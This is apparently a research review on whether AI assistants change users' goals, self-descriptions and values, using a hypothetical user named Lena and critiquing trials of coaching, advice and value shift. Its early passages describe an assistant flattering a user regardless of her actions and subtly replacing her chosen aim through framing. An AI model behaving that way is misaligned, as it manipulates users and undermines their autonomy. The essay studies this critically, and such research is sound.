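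| Replaces her aim with tact | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Helps her reason her way to a new aim | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the supportive version, Lena asks for help refusing work, and the assistant rehearses refusals with her and asks why she gave in on Tuesday. It should also check now and then whether she still wants to be assertive. Otherwise it could hold her to an ideal she has outgrown, which is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

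Flattery is harder to spot because it concerns the quality Lena cares about. She tells the assistant that she raised an objection in the meeting and then withdrew it, and the assistant congratulates her on her firmness. Her aim hasn't changed, and she is pleased. She can see that she is being praised, but she mistakes the praise for an assessment of what she did. The assistant would have praised her whatever she did, and if she knew that, she would probably stop believing the praise.

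Suppose a user wants to become more assertive, and her assistant replaces that aim with tact without ever arguing that tact is better. It offers tactful wording first, describes her blunter drafts as risky and responds more warmly when she lets something go. After a year she says that assertiveness was never really her. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, this may not count as manipulation, because perhaps nobody intended it. Under Klenk's account, it would count if the assistant's choice of words had nothing to do with showing her good reasons. It would also be a mild form of what researchers who study real conversations call situational disempowerment.

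In the last version, Lena notices that she dreads Mondays even after meetings where she spoke up. The assistant asks what she would want from work if nobody there interrupted her, and she returns to the idea of her own practice. The assistant sets out the case for leaving and for staying, including the possibility that she is avoiding a skill she would need with clients anyway. She talks to Daniel, who is worried about the mortgage. She takes on two small clients at weekends, finds she likes the work but hates sending invoices, and hands in her notice in the autumn.

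A questionnaire about her ideals in January and December would not distinguish this from the year in which tact replaced her aim. In both, she has given up her original ideal and is content with the new one. The differences are in the transcripts, her conversations with other people, and the weekends she spent finding out whether the new aim suited her.

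## Can an assistant help people reach aims they already hold?

In the best version of Lena's year, she wants to be more assertive, asks an assistant for help and gets it. To test whether assistants help in this way, researchers need to let people name an aim, compare them with similar people who had no assistant, and check later how much progress everyone has made. A few trials come close to this design. Others measure whether people feel better after a conversation, which is worth knowing but doesn't show whether they got closer to their aim, because Lena could feel better without having refused any extra work.

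### Coaching toward goals people chose

The longest trial predates ChatGPT. In *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022) studied undergraduates at a British business school from November 2019 to August 2020. The students named two challenging goals before being assigned to groups, so they chose them without a chatbot's help. One group then used Coach Vici, a scripted chatbot that asked why a goal mattered and whether it was realistic, helped students choose actions and checked on their progress.

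Students regularly rated their success on each goal and its difficulty, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a score. Over ten months, the average score rose from 26.1 to 41.1 among students with Vici and from 27.2 to 35.0 in a control group that received only a fact sheet. The final gap is about 0.37 standard deviations, which is modest but useful for something so cheap.

The true effect may be smaller, because many students dropped out. *Coaching at Scale* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) appears to describe the same trial. Of the 134 students assigned to Vici, only 97 used it and answered the second survey, and 75 finished. The analysis therefore compares students who kept up with a coach for months to students who only had to keep answering surveys, and people who persist with a chatbot may also persist with their goals. The paper found no significant improvement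 in well-being, resilience or stress.

Students with human coaches finished with almost the same average score as those with Vici, 41.2. But they came from an earlier trial with its own control group, and their coaching had ended three months before the final survey, while Vici's users could keep using it. So the similar scores are weak evidence that the two kinds of coach are equally good.

Newer coaches use large language models (LLMs), which can respond to whatever a person writes. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly British and American, to three ways of setting goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach built on Claude Sonnet. Another spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions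 on similar themes. The third group just typed in their goals.

Two weeks later, the researchers analysed ratings from 323 people, who scored their progress from 1 to 7. Leon's group averaged 3.45, the questionnaire group 3.34 and the third group, which had no support, 3.02. Leon's advantage over no support was 0.33 of a standard deviation. Its advantage over the questionnaire was only 0.08 and far from statistically significant, so much of the benefit may have come from spending 20 minutes thinking about one's goals. However, 53 people abandoned the questionnaire. Those who finished it may have been unusually patient, which could have made Leon's advantage look smaller.

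The paper's title credits accountability, but Leon's users made hardly any more progress than the questionnaire group, so there was little extra progress for accountability to explain. They did feel more answerable for their goals than the questionnaire group, by 0.43 of a standard deviation, and people who felt more answerable reported more progress. Accountability is a plausible mechanism, and it fits the finding that partners help by challenging each other, since Lena may try harder if she knows Daniel will ask how it went.

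Talking to Leon changed which goals people set, but it didn't make those goals fit their interests and values better. About 40% of the goals in Leon's group had nothing to do with work, compared with 13% among people who had no support and 11% in the questionnaire group. The researchers had told Leon to follow users' priorities even when these lay outside their careers, so the conversations may have uncovered aims that mattered more to people, and may also have created some. Nobody recorded what participants wanted before they talked to Leon, so the trial can't show how many of these aims were new.

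### Who puts the goal into words

Leon's users ended up with more specific goals, and specific goals generally work better than vague ones. An assistant can easily improve a goal's wording, but that doesn't always make people keener to pursue it. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, compared five chatbots in a study of 543 people in Britain. The simplest chatbot asked two fixed questions. The most elaborate one guided people step by step, made suggestions and asked for missing details, such as a date or a way to measure success.

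People who used the elaborate chatbot set more specific goals than those who used the simple one (3.62 out of 4, against 2.15), but had a lower intention to act on their plans (5.22 out of 7, against 5.87). The researchers suggest that a detailed plan makes the effort more obvious, or that people felt the chatbot was taking over. If the first explanation is right, the lower intention might just be more realistic. The experiment ended once people had set their goals, so it didn't measure who went on to act.

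Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) did follow people up in *Optimized but Unowned*. Early in 2026, they asked 470 American adults to write about the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The other half had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written based on their accounts of the year.

| Measure | People wrote the goals | AI wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of wording (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
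| Feeling that the goals were their own (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| The goal "reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row covers the 332 people who returned and relies on their own reports. The gap is large, and people with low confidence in their general abilities lost the most ownership of their goals. Someone like Lena, who doubts that she can stand up for herself, might be especially tempted to let an assistant write her goals and especially likely to feel that they belong to someone else.

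Chi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this loss of ownership, which statistically accounted for about a third of the effect on action. Another explanation is that the AI often chose the wrong goals. The writing task covered people's past year, not what they wanted next, so GPT-5.2 had to guess their aims, while people who wrote their own goals could choose anything. Participants also could not reject or reword the AI's goals. The experiment is strong evidence against handing people finished goals, but it is less informative about an assistant that helps Lena word an aim she has already explained.

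### Showing people a better version of themselves

Some systems go further and show users the person they might become. In "Future You", which researchers at MIT and elsewhere introduced in 2024, people aged 18 to 30 chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. The simulation has an artificially aged portrait and an invented life story based on the user's goals. After one session, users reported less anxiety and felt more connected to their future selves. That connection might encourage someone to plan ahead, but it isn't itself progress toward their goals. The simulation also presents invented experiences as its own past, which could make one possible life seem more certain than it is.

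*AI Twin* tested the idea on a skill its users already wanted to improve. Twenty South Korean adults role-played conversations in English with three versions of a practice system. One gave written corrections of their mistakes. Another rephrased what they said in better English, using a neutral synthetic voice. The third did the same in a clone of the learner's voice, so learners heard themselves speaking more fluently.

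The researchers measured emotional engagement, which combined enjoyment, interest and freedom from anxiety, on a scale from 1 to 6. It averaged 4.03 with written corrections, 4.77 with the neutral voice and 4.83 with the learner's own voice. The difference between the two voices was not significant, so most of the benefit seems to have come from replacing written corrections with spoken rephrasing. Still, 13 of the 20 learners said the version with their own voice motivated them most. One found that hearing it made success feel within reach, but also felt "a bit timid" about the gap between the two versions.

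Each learner's sessions took about an hour in total, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's English improved. Nine learners said the version in their own voice taught them more, and nine said written corrections did. Some felt they learned less from rephrasing because it didn't explain their mistakes. A fluent version shows learners what to aim for, but they may also need to know what they got wrong.

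*Rewriting the Self* found a similar problem with constructive rewording. Twenty-eight people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience, and GPT-4o rewrote each account in the first person. Participants rated both versions on scales from 1 to 5. On average, the new version scored 0.61 higher for fitting the self they wanted to be, but 1.29 lower for fitting their current self and 1.93 lower for their sense of owning the text.

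This looks like affirmation without verification, because the AI's descriptions of who people wanted to be felt more accurate than its descriptions of who they were now. One participant could not visit his family because of his visa. The rewritten account said he could find ways to stay connected and supported, which he dismissed as "empty talk". Another found the text so positive that it made their "dark side seem even darker". Others welcomed the more hopeful voice, and one said that reading it aloud felt like making a promise to act.

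Negative emotions also fell, by 0.61 on a five-point scale, but the study had no comparison group, so some people might have felt better simply because time had passed since they wrote about something upsetting. The fall in ownership is less surprising given that people were comparing the AI's text with one they had just written themselves. The study didn't test whether a more accurate rewrite would have worked better, but it suggests trying one. If Lena writes "I gave in again," an assistant could acknowledge that she gave in before helping her plan the next refusal, instead of having her declare that she is learning to hold her ground.

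Chi and colleagues recommend that assistants revise a user's draft instead of writing from scratch, because this should preserve the user's sense of ownership. But in *Rewriting the Self*, the AI revised users' own drafts and their sense of ownership still fell sharply. Letting users control each change may matter more. Participants could edit the AI's text, and one objected to the word "commit" because it sounded more certain than they felt. However, they edited the text only after rating it, so the ratings don't show whether editing restored any sense of ownership.

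### Personal advice and well-being

Most people who ask an assistant about their lives describe a problem and ask what to do, rather than following a coaching programme. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran the largest trial of this kind of advice, with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes discussing health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests with it. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

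By then, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, and people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. But 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, so the first figure probably reflects, in part, that many people will try something a chatbot recommends, or at least say they did.

The advice didn't improve well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group on a combined measure of mood, mental health and life satisfaction. At follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The early gap doesn't mean the advice harmed people, because the chat about hobbies gave the control group a temporary lift, and thinking about a problem may be less enjoyable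 than thinking about a hobby. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show how either conversation compares with none at all.

People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps acting on almost any sensible suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who were ready to make changes were already more likely to feel better.

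Schöne, Salecha and colleagues, in *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, had more encouraging results with conversations designed around psychological exercises. They randomly assigned 2,922 people to a control chatbot or to one of four others, each with a different exercise: savouring a good experience, expressing gratitude to someone, reflecting on what gave their life meaning, or retelling their life as a hero's journey. All four improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning in the short term, and reduced anxiety and depressed mood. They also made people more interested in seeing a human therapist, including some who had been unwilling to see one.

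The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A gratitude exercise is designed to make someone feel better, while discussing a failing relationship may first make them feel worse. Schöne and colleagues also measured short-term effects, and in the advice trial even the benefit of talking about hobbies had disappeared within three weeks. The researchers caution against applying their results to all emotional support from AI.

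Neither study measured whether people made progress toward an aim they had named. Luettgau and colleagues let participants choose a topic but didn't record what they hoped to achieve. In the other study, the chatbot chose the exercise. If Lena finally refuses to do her colleague's work and spends a tense week in the office, her mood might drop even as she becomes more like the person she wants to be. A trial that measured only her well-being would count that as a failure.

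The advice trial offers some support for the idea that an assistant needs to know the person it is helping. When GPT-4o had access to participants' personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Their well-being at follow-up was also slightly higher, though still no better than the control group's. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had flattered them more. The trial didn't vary flattery, so it may not have been the cause, but the result is a reason not to assume that advice suits people because they follow it.

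## Do conversations with the same assistant shift people's self-concepts and values, and make them more alike?

An assistant that helps Lena become more assertive may also change her in ways she didn't ask for. Because so many people talk to the same few models, even a small side effect could shift much of the public in one direction or make people somewhat more alike. Two experiments from 2026 looked for such changes. One measured how people described themselves before and after a chat, and the other measured how they ranked their values.

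### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 92 American adults to talk to GPT-4o about either personal or impersonal topics. Personal topics included what people were most grateful for and what they would do if time and money were no object, while impersonal topics included why cats are so popular on the internet. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers instructed the chatbot only to discuss the user's topic in short, natural sentences and did not assign it a personality.

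Before and after the chat, participants rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100. Twelve of the traits were flattering, such as cheerful and confident, and eight were unflattering, such as cranky and stingy. GPT-4o rated itself on the same list 100 times, and the researchers averaged its answers. The chatbot has to come across consistently for this study, but it matters little whether it really has a personality. Participants' average ratings of the chatbot closely matched its ratings of itself (a correlation of .95).

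To compare a person with the chatbot, the researchers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on every trait and ignores their direction:

distance = |person's rating − chatbot's rating| for trait 1 + the same for trait 2 + … + the same for trait 20

They expressed ratings as fractions of 100 and added up the differences across the 20 traits, so the largest possible distance between a person and the chatbot was 20. If Lena rated her confidence at 40 and the chatbot rated its own at 73, that trait would add 0.33. Dividing a distance by 20 gives the average difference per trait, which is easier to interpret.

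| Distance | Before | After | Points per trait, before | Points per trait, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4o, personal topics | 4.188 | 3.832 | 20.9 | 19.2 |
| From GPT-4o, impersonal topics | 4.545 | 4.384 | 22.7 | 21.9 |
| Between participants, personal topics | 5.319 | 5.065 | 26.6 | 25.3 |

People who discussed personal topics moved closer to the chatbot by less than two points per trait on a 100-point scale. The other group moved by less than one point, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups was significant (p = .026) but only about one point per trait. The movement toward the chatbot was small compared with ordinary variation, since participants' two ratings of themselves differed by about eight points per trait in one direction or the other.

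In the personal group, 33 of 46 participants (72%) said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. That is unsurprising because the change was small, but it means that asking users whether an assistant has affected them would be a poor way to find out.

Direct labelling, as when an assistant calls Lena a people-pleaser, probably explains little of the result, because the listed traits came up explicitly in only 13 of 1,919 turns. But the researchers searched for keywords, so they would have missed a remark such as "you sound like someone who gives a lot."

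### Becoming like the chatbot, or feeling better about oneself

GPT-4o described itself flatteringly, giving itself about 80 for enthusiastic and 79 for cheerful, but only 13 for cranky and 10 for stingy. People who come to think better of themselves, for whatever reason, will therefore usually move closer to GPT-4o's self-description.

The average ratings fit this simpler explanation well. Across all participants, ratings fell for all eight unflattering traits, with drops of about six points for cranky, hot-tempered and stingy. Ratings for enthusiastic rose by five points. The personal prompts could have caused some of this regardless of the chatbot's personality, because several were about proud accomplishments, treasured memories and gratitude. Writing about the same things in a diary might also make people feel less cranky.

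The traits on which people already rated themselves above the chatbot are more informative, because those ratings should have fallen if participants were taking on its personality. The average rating for loyal fell by two points and the one for affectionate by slightly less than one, but the ratings for generous and organized rose a little. These changes are too small and mixed to show which explanation is right.

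A better test would give the chatbot different personalities. If people who talked to a cranky chatbot then described themselves as crankier, a general lift in mood could hardly explain it. Li and colleagues kept the default personality because most people use chatbots that way. That makes their experiment more realistic, but it leaves the cause of the change uncertain.

In either case, nine minutes of chat can't have made anyone much less hot-tempered. What changed was how people described themselves.

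### Ratings can converge without a conversation

The experiment followed the design of *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (2024), in which Christopher Welker and colleagues put people in groups of four and had each person talk to each of the others. Partners tended to describe themselves more similarly after talking, and those whose self-descriptions moved closer together enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues found a similar link with enjoyment among people who talked to GPT-4o.

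Izuma and Kakinuma (2025) pointed out in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations* that Welker's study had no group that skipped the conversation. This matters because people often answer a questionnaire more consistently the second time. Suppose two people would both rate their loyalty at 70 if they thought about it carefully. They hastily answer 60 and 80 the first time, then 68 and 73 the second time. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, though neither person's view of their own loyalty has changed. Their simulation showed that more consistent answers can produce apparent convergence when people's ratings are also positively correlated, as they would be if most people rated themselves more loyal than stingy.

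Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025) responded in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma* by recruiting 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, with no arranged conversation in between. Their ratings also converged, but the ratings of people who had talked converged more, by 0.28 of a standard deviation after one conversation and 0.54 across all their conversations. Some of the human effect therefore seems to be real, though smaller than it first appeared. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned people to talk or not, instead of recruiting the comparison group later.

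The same problem affects the GPT-4o experiment, because more careful answers would also bring people closer to the chatbot's fixed ratings. Li and colleagues argue that their comparison group, which discussed impersonal topics, rules this out because both groups rated themselves twice. This is a good but incomplete defence of the difference between the groups, since someone who has just spent nine minutes discussing their life may think harder about the second questionnaire than someone who has discussed an impersonal topic such as cats.

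The defence doesn't apply to the finding that participants became more alike. Li and colleagues tested for convergence only in the personal group, so their results don't show whether people who talked about impersonal topics converged just as much. Everyone in the experiment also talked with an AI, so there was no group without a conversation to compare them with. Without either comparison, the whole drop of 1.3 points per trait could be due to participants answering more carefully.

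The statistical test also makes the convergence look more certain than it is. The 46 people form 1,035 pairs, and the researchers analysed these pairs as though they were independent, but each person belongs to 45 of them. If one person with very unusual answers gives more typical ones the second time, up to 45 distances can shrink at once. The reported significance (p < .001) is therefore misleading, although the average drop was calculated correctly.

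Human conversation doesn't always make people more alike. In *Hyperscanning shows friends explore and strangers converge in conversation*, Speer, Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and colleagues (2024) tracked brain activity and language, and found that strangers tended to converge while friends explored new ground. Even if conversation does make people more alike, an assistant may affect a whole population differently than human partners do. Lena might become a little more like Daniel while her colleague becomes a little more like her own husband, and the two women could end up less alike. When everyone talks to the same assistant, any pull toward its personality is a pull toward roughly the same point. But assistants also adapt to their users, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how the chatbot's personality came across in each conversation.

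### Moving in the same direction and becoming more alike

When people align with the same chatbot, many of them can move in the same direction and still differ from one another as much as before. Li and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that convergence follows "inevitably." Suppose three people rate their enthusiasm at 20, 50 and 80, and the assistant rates its own at 80.

| What happens | New ratings | Average rating | Average gap between two people | Average distance from the assistant |
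|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20, 50, 80 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Everyone rises by 10 points | 30, 60, 90 | 60 | 40 | 27 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the group's average | 35, 50, 65 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone moves a third of the way to the assistant | 40, 60, 80 | 60 | 27 | 20 |

When everyone rises by 10 points, the group moves closer to the assistant on average, but its members differ from one another as much as before. When everyone moves halfway to the group's average, they become much more alike, but the group is no closer to the assistant on average. The last row is the only one in which people both move toward the assistant and become more alike, because those furthest from the assistant move the most.

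In their experiment, Li and colleagues found no significant relationship between how far people started from the chatbot and how far they moved toward it. With 92 participants, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest relationship, but it gives little support to the idea that people who differed most from the chatbot moved furthest toward it.

Common shifts and convergence are worrying for different reasons. A common shift could take people away from their own ideals while leaving them as varied as before. If an assistant made all its users somewhat more ambitious, that might suit Lena, who wants to stop doing her colleague's work, but not a man who is trying to put his family before his career. Convergence reduces variety, which can matter even to people who are happy with how they have changed. If everyone in a profession has similar priorities, they may all overlook the same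 problems.

### A temporary shift toward personal values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested for both kinds of change in a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner preferred to live. The others concerned an 18-year-old whose stepfather wanted him to give up a sports scholarship and study law, and a 23-year-old who was about to move out while his family was short of money and relied on him for care. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and answered a questionnaire about their own values.

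Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The assistants had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The experiment therefore measured the effect of conversing with AI compared with reading AI-written text, not the total effect of using AI.

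The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into four broad groups. Openness to change covers values such as independence and new experience, and self-enhancement covers achievement and power. Conservation includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence is concern for other people and the wider world. The first two groups have a personal focus and the last two a social focus. Participants read short descriptions of people and rated how much each person was like them, from 1 to 6.

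Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. This leaves the person's value priorities. They then calculated one number:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

The weights are the numbers of questions on each group of values. A score of zero means equal focus on personal and social values, and a higher score means more focus on personal values.

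At the start, all four groups leaned slightly toward social values, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, personal focus rose relative to the control group by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37). These effects are moderate for a conversation of about ten minutes that wasn't meant to change anyone's values. The differences between the three assistants were too small to distinguish in this study.

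Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. People's raw ratings for self-transcendence, or concern for others, hardly changed, but they gave higher ratings overall, so concern for others became somewhat less important relative to their other values.

By the next dilemma, the groups that had used an assistant no longer differed significantly from the control group, with gaps between −0.06 and 0.08. The gap closed because personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the three assistant groups and rose by 0.11 in the control group. The extra effect of the conversation disappeared, but not everyone had returned to their starting point.

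A shift that fades this quickly could still matter if someone makes a decision during it. Suppose Lena asks an assistant what to consider about a job in another city and accepts the offer that evening. She may have given ambition slightly more weight than she would have the next morning. She probably wouldn't blame the assistant, since it never told her what to do. In the experiment, participants' ratings of how much they liked or trusted the assistants didn't predict who shifted.

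### Why people shifted toward personal values

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the assistants may explain the direction of the shift. Earlier studies found that the leading models' responses tend to reflect the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies, which give more weight to achievement and autonomy. If so, the assistants had this effect even on Americans, who already live in such a society.

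The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The conversations also took longer than reading the fixed text, so people spent a median of 3.7 more minutes on the second dilemma. People in the conversations had to respond to questions and put their thoughts into words. Each dilemma involved someone whose own plans conflicted with what others wanted, and thinking about those plans for longer might make anyone's ambitions more prominent. A group that discussed the dilemmas with another person would help show whether the shift depends on AI.

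We also don't know whether the shift affected the advice people gave, because the researchers didn't score whether participants recommended taking the job or staying with the partner. A participant could have rated achievement higher and still advised staying.

### Values and advice stayed varied

People's value priorities moved in the same direction, but the experiment detected no convergence in which values they put first. If anything, these rankings became slightly more varied immediately after the conversations. However, the experiment could have missed a modest amount of convergence because, with only 50 people in each group, it was better at detecting a change in the average than a change in the differences between people.

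People who had talked to an assistant became more alike in one way, and only at the third dilemma: they differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others. Two people might both rank achievement above tradition, for example, but one might put it far above and the other only just above. Relative to the control group, variation in this strength fell by 39% of its original level, partly because the control group's profiles became more varied. Oddly, the effect appeared after the average shift had faded, and the researchers offer no clear reason for this. The result held up under several alternative calculations, so it deserves a follow-up study.

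The advice people wrote after talking with an assistant didn't converge either. It was no more alike than the control group's, even though the assistants gave different people similar replies. Rahman and colleagues measured how close texts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. Replies from the same assistant to different people about the same dilemma scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on average, while the messages people typed scored between 0.49 and 0.56.

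Participants picked up language from their conversations. The share of words in their advice that also appeared in the assistant's replies was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for their own conversation than for someone else's about the same dilemma. They seem to have drawn on the parts of the conversation that answered their own questions. This may have kept their advice varied, since two people can take different things from very similar replies. How much someone borrowed from the assistant didn't explain how far their values shifted, so repeating its words was probably not the main cause of the shift.

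### Convergence in writing and ideas

The evidence for convergence is stronger when AI contributes directly to what people write. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, researchers had found by 2024 that stories written with ideas from AI were more alike than stories written without them. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski reported a similar effect on brainstorming that year. In 2025, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found that AI writing suggestions pulled non-Western users toward Western styles and made their writing less distinctive.

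How people used AI probably explains much of the difference from the advice experiment. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase puts the model's words straight into their text, and if thousands of people accept the same phrase, their texts will look alike. Rahman and colleagues' participants finished talking to the assistant before they started writing, and the editor blocked pasting, so they had to remember any idea they used and put it in their own words.

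People who produce similar texts with an assistant don't necessarily see themselves in similar ways. If Lena and another woman both ask an assistant to write an email refusing extra work, the two emails may be almost identical. But Lena might be trying to become more assertive, while the other woman has always been blunt and wants to sound polite. Their ideas of themselves may be as different as before, even though their emails have converged.

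Writing can still affect what people believe. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2026 that writing with an assistant biased toward one side of an issue shifted people's attitudes toward that side. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, most participants were unaware of the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. People sometimes work out what they think from what they have just written, so this could happen with self-descriptions too. If Lena lets an assistant write her annual self-assessment, she may start to believe she is the "collaborative and adaptable" employee it describes. But the researchers had deliberately biased the assistants, and opinions on public issues may be easier to change than beliefs about oneself.

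### Reports that AI makes people "more robot-like"

The August 2026 news story *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn* (Nield, 2026) suggested a more dramatic kind of convergence. It described a paper in *AI & Society* in which Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues propose that people who often deal with customer-service robots may start to copy how the robots communicate, and may drop some of their own quirks because a standard request gets a better response. The researchers call this "robotoid humanness."

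The paper is entirely theoretical and reports no tests on people. Nield says so clearly, but in its press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, the University of Birmingham states that the research "has found" that such interactions can reshape how consumers see themselves. A reader could easily take this for an experimental result.

The idea is plausible in a limited form. Many people already shorten their sentences for an automated phone system, just as they speak more slowly to someone learning their language, but they may not talk that way at home. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that people who use these systems more become more formulaic with other people too, and that this isn't because formulaic people prefer automated service. General assistants may have less of this effect than customer-service systems,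 because they can understand rambling messages.

### Whether people's life goals converge

Neither experiment measured life goals. Li and colleagues asked about traits, and Rahman and colleagues asked about values, which are broader than goals. Of two people who value achievement, one might want to open a bakery and the other to finish a doctorate. Two people with different values might both want to become lawyers, one for the status and the other to defend tenants. People's goals could become more alike while their values stayed different, or their values could become more alike while their goals stayed different.

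People's goals can shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, as they did in the trial of Leon, the AI career coach. About 40% of the goals set by Leon's users were outside work, compared with 13% among people who had no support, which made the mix of goals more even. If we picked two goals at random, the chance that one concerned work and the other didn't would be about 23% in the group without support and 48% in Leon's group.

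This count could also miss convergence. If most of the goals outside work were to exercise more and sleep better, Leon's users might have become more alike in their private lives while the overall mix of goals became more even. Researchers would need to compare the content of the goals.

If an assistant often suggested that unhappy accountants set up their own practices, each accountant would see only that the idea suited them, not that others had received it too. An experiment could look for such patterns by asking people to write down their aims for the next few years, then randomly assigning them to discuss those aims with the same assistant, with different assistants or with another person. If the first group's aims became more alike than the others', the shared assistant would be a likely cause. The researchers would also have to check whether people still held the new aims later, because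 an assistant can suggest the same attractive idea to thousands of users without many of them acting on it.

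## What changes after days or weeks of use?

In the single-conversation experiments, people's self-descriptions changed only slightly, and the shift toward personal values had faded by the next dilemma. But Lena talks to her assistant most evenings. Small changes could add up over weeks, or shrink as she gets used to the assistant.

Five randomised experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence about use over periods of five days to eight weeks. The researchers mostly measured attitudes to AI, social life, well-being and political opinion. They don't report whether anyone's ideal self, trait ratings or value priorities changed. The table lists the outcome from each experiment that is closest to a goal or self-concept.

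| What the researchers assigned at random | People | Length | Closest outcome to an aim or self-concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice from a personalised or unpersonalised chatbot | 992 | 5 days | Self-efficacy |
| Personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with ChatGPT | 981 | 28 days | Whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues |
| An AI that seeks or avoids a relationship with the user | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Intention to seek AI companionship |
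| Giving up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day | 625 | 2 weeks, with a follow-up 2 weeks later | Feelings of competence and autonomy |
| Covert persuasion, no persuasion or one openly persuasive conversation | 3,160 | 8 weeks | None (opinion on an economic policy) |

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can handle difficulties and reach their goals, so it is part of their self-concept. Feeling competent (capable) and autonomous (acting by one's own choice) is closely related. Wanting AI companionship is an aim, though a narrow one. A preference about whom to confide in could affect who influences a person's ideals and self-descriptions, though it is neither of these itself.

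### Repetition and personalisation

An assistant might affect Lena more as the weeks pass because it has learned about her, or because she keeps using it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations in *Tailored to you* (2026). They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, covering topics such as setting boundaries and showing appreciation.

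For one group, the chatbot started afresh each day. For the second, it received summaries of earlier conversations. For the third, it received a profile based on a long survey about the participant's life, habits and psychological traits. Everyone completed the survey, but only the third group's chatbot could use it.

Most of the changes came with repeated use. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and more useful. These ratings rose by about 0.15 points per session, or roughly 0.6 points between the first day and the last. People also became more willing to take its advice and described their conversations as more intimate. Personalisation had no detectable effect on ratings of closeness, competence or usefulness.

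By the end, participants were also more accepting of other people's use of chatbots. Their approval of sharing intimate information with a chatbot rose by 0.74 points, and their approval of seeking friendship from one rose by 0.47. These changes in attitudes to AI don't show whether participants came to see themselves differently.

The evidence on the effects of repeated use is weaker than the evidence on personalisation. The researchers assigned personalisation at random, but everyone used a chatbot, so they could only study repetition by comparing later days with earlier ones. The topic changed from day to day, and people may have answered the same questions differently once the questions were familiar. A group that answered the questions for five days without a chatbot would have helped rule out these other explanations.

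Personalisation did have some effects. When the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, the number of things people disclosed about themselves rose by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 in the unpersonalised group. People's own ratings of how much they had disclosed didn't differ between groups, so those who disclosed more may not have noticed. Both personalised groups were also less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, and they acknowledge that its different instructions may explain the result instead.

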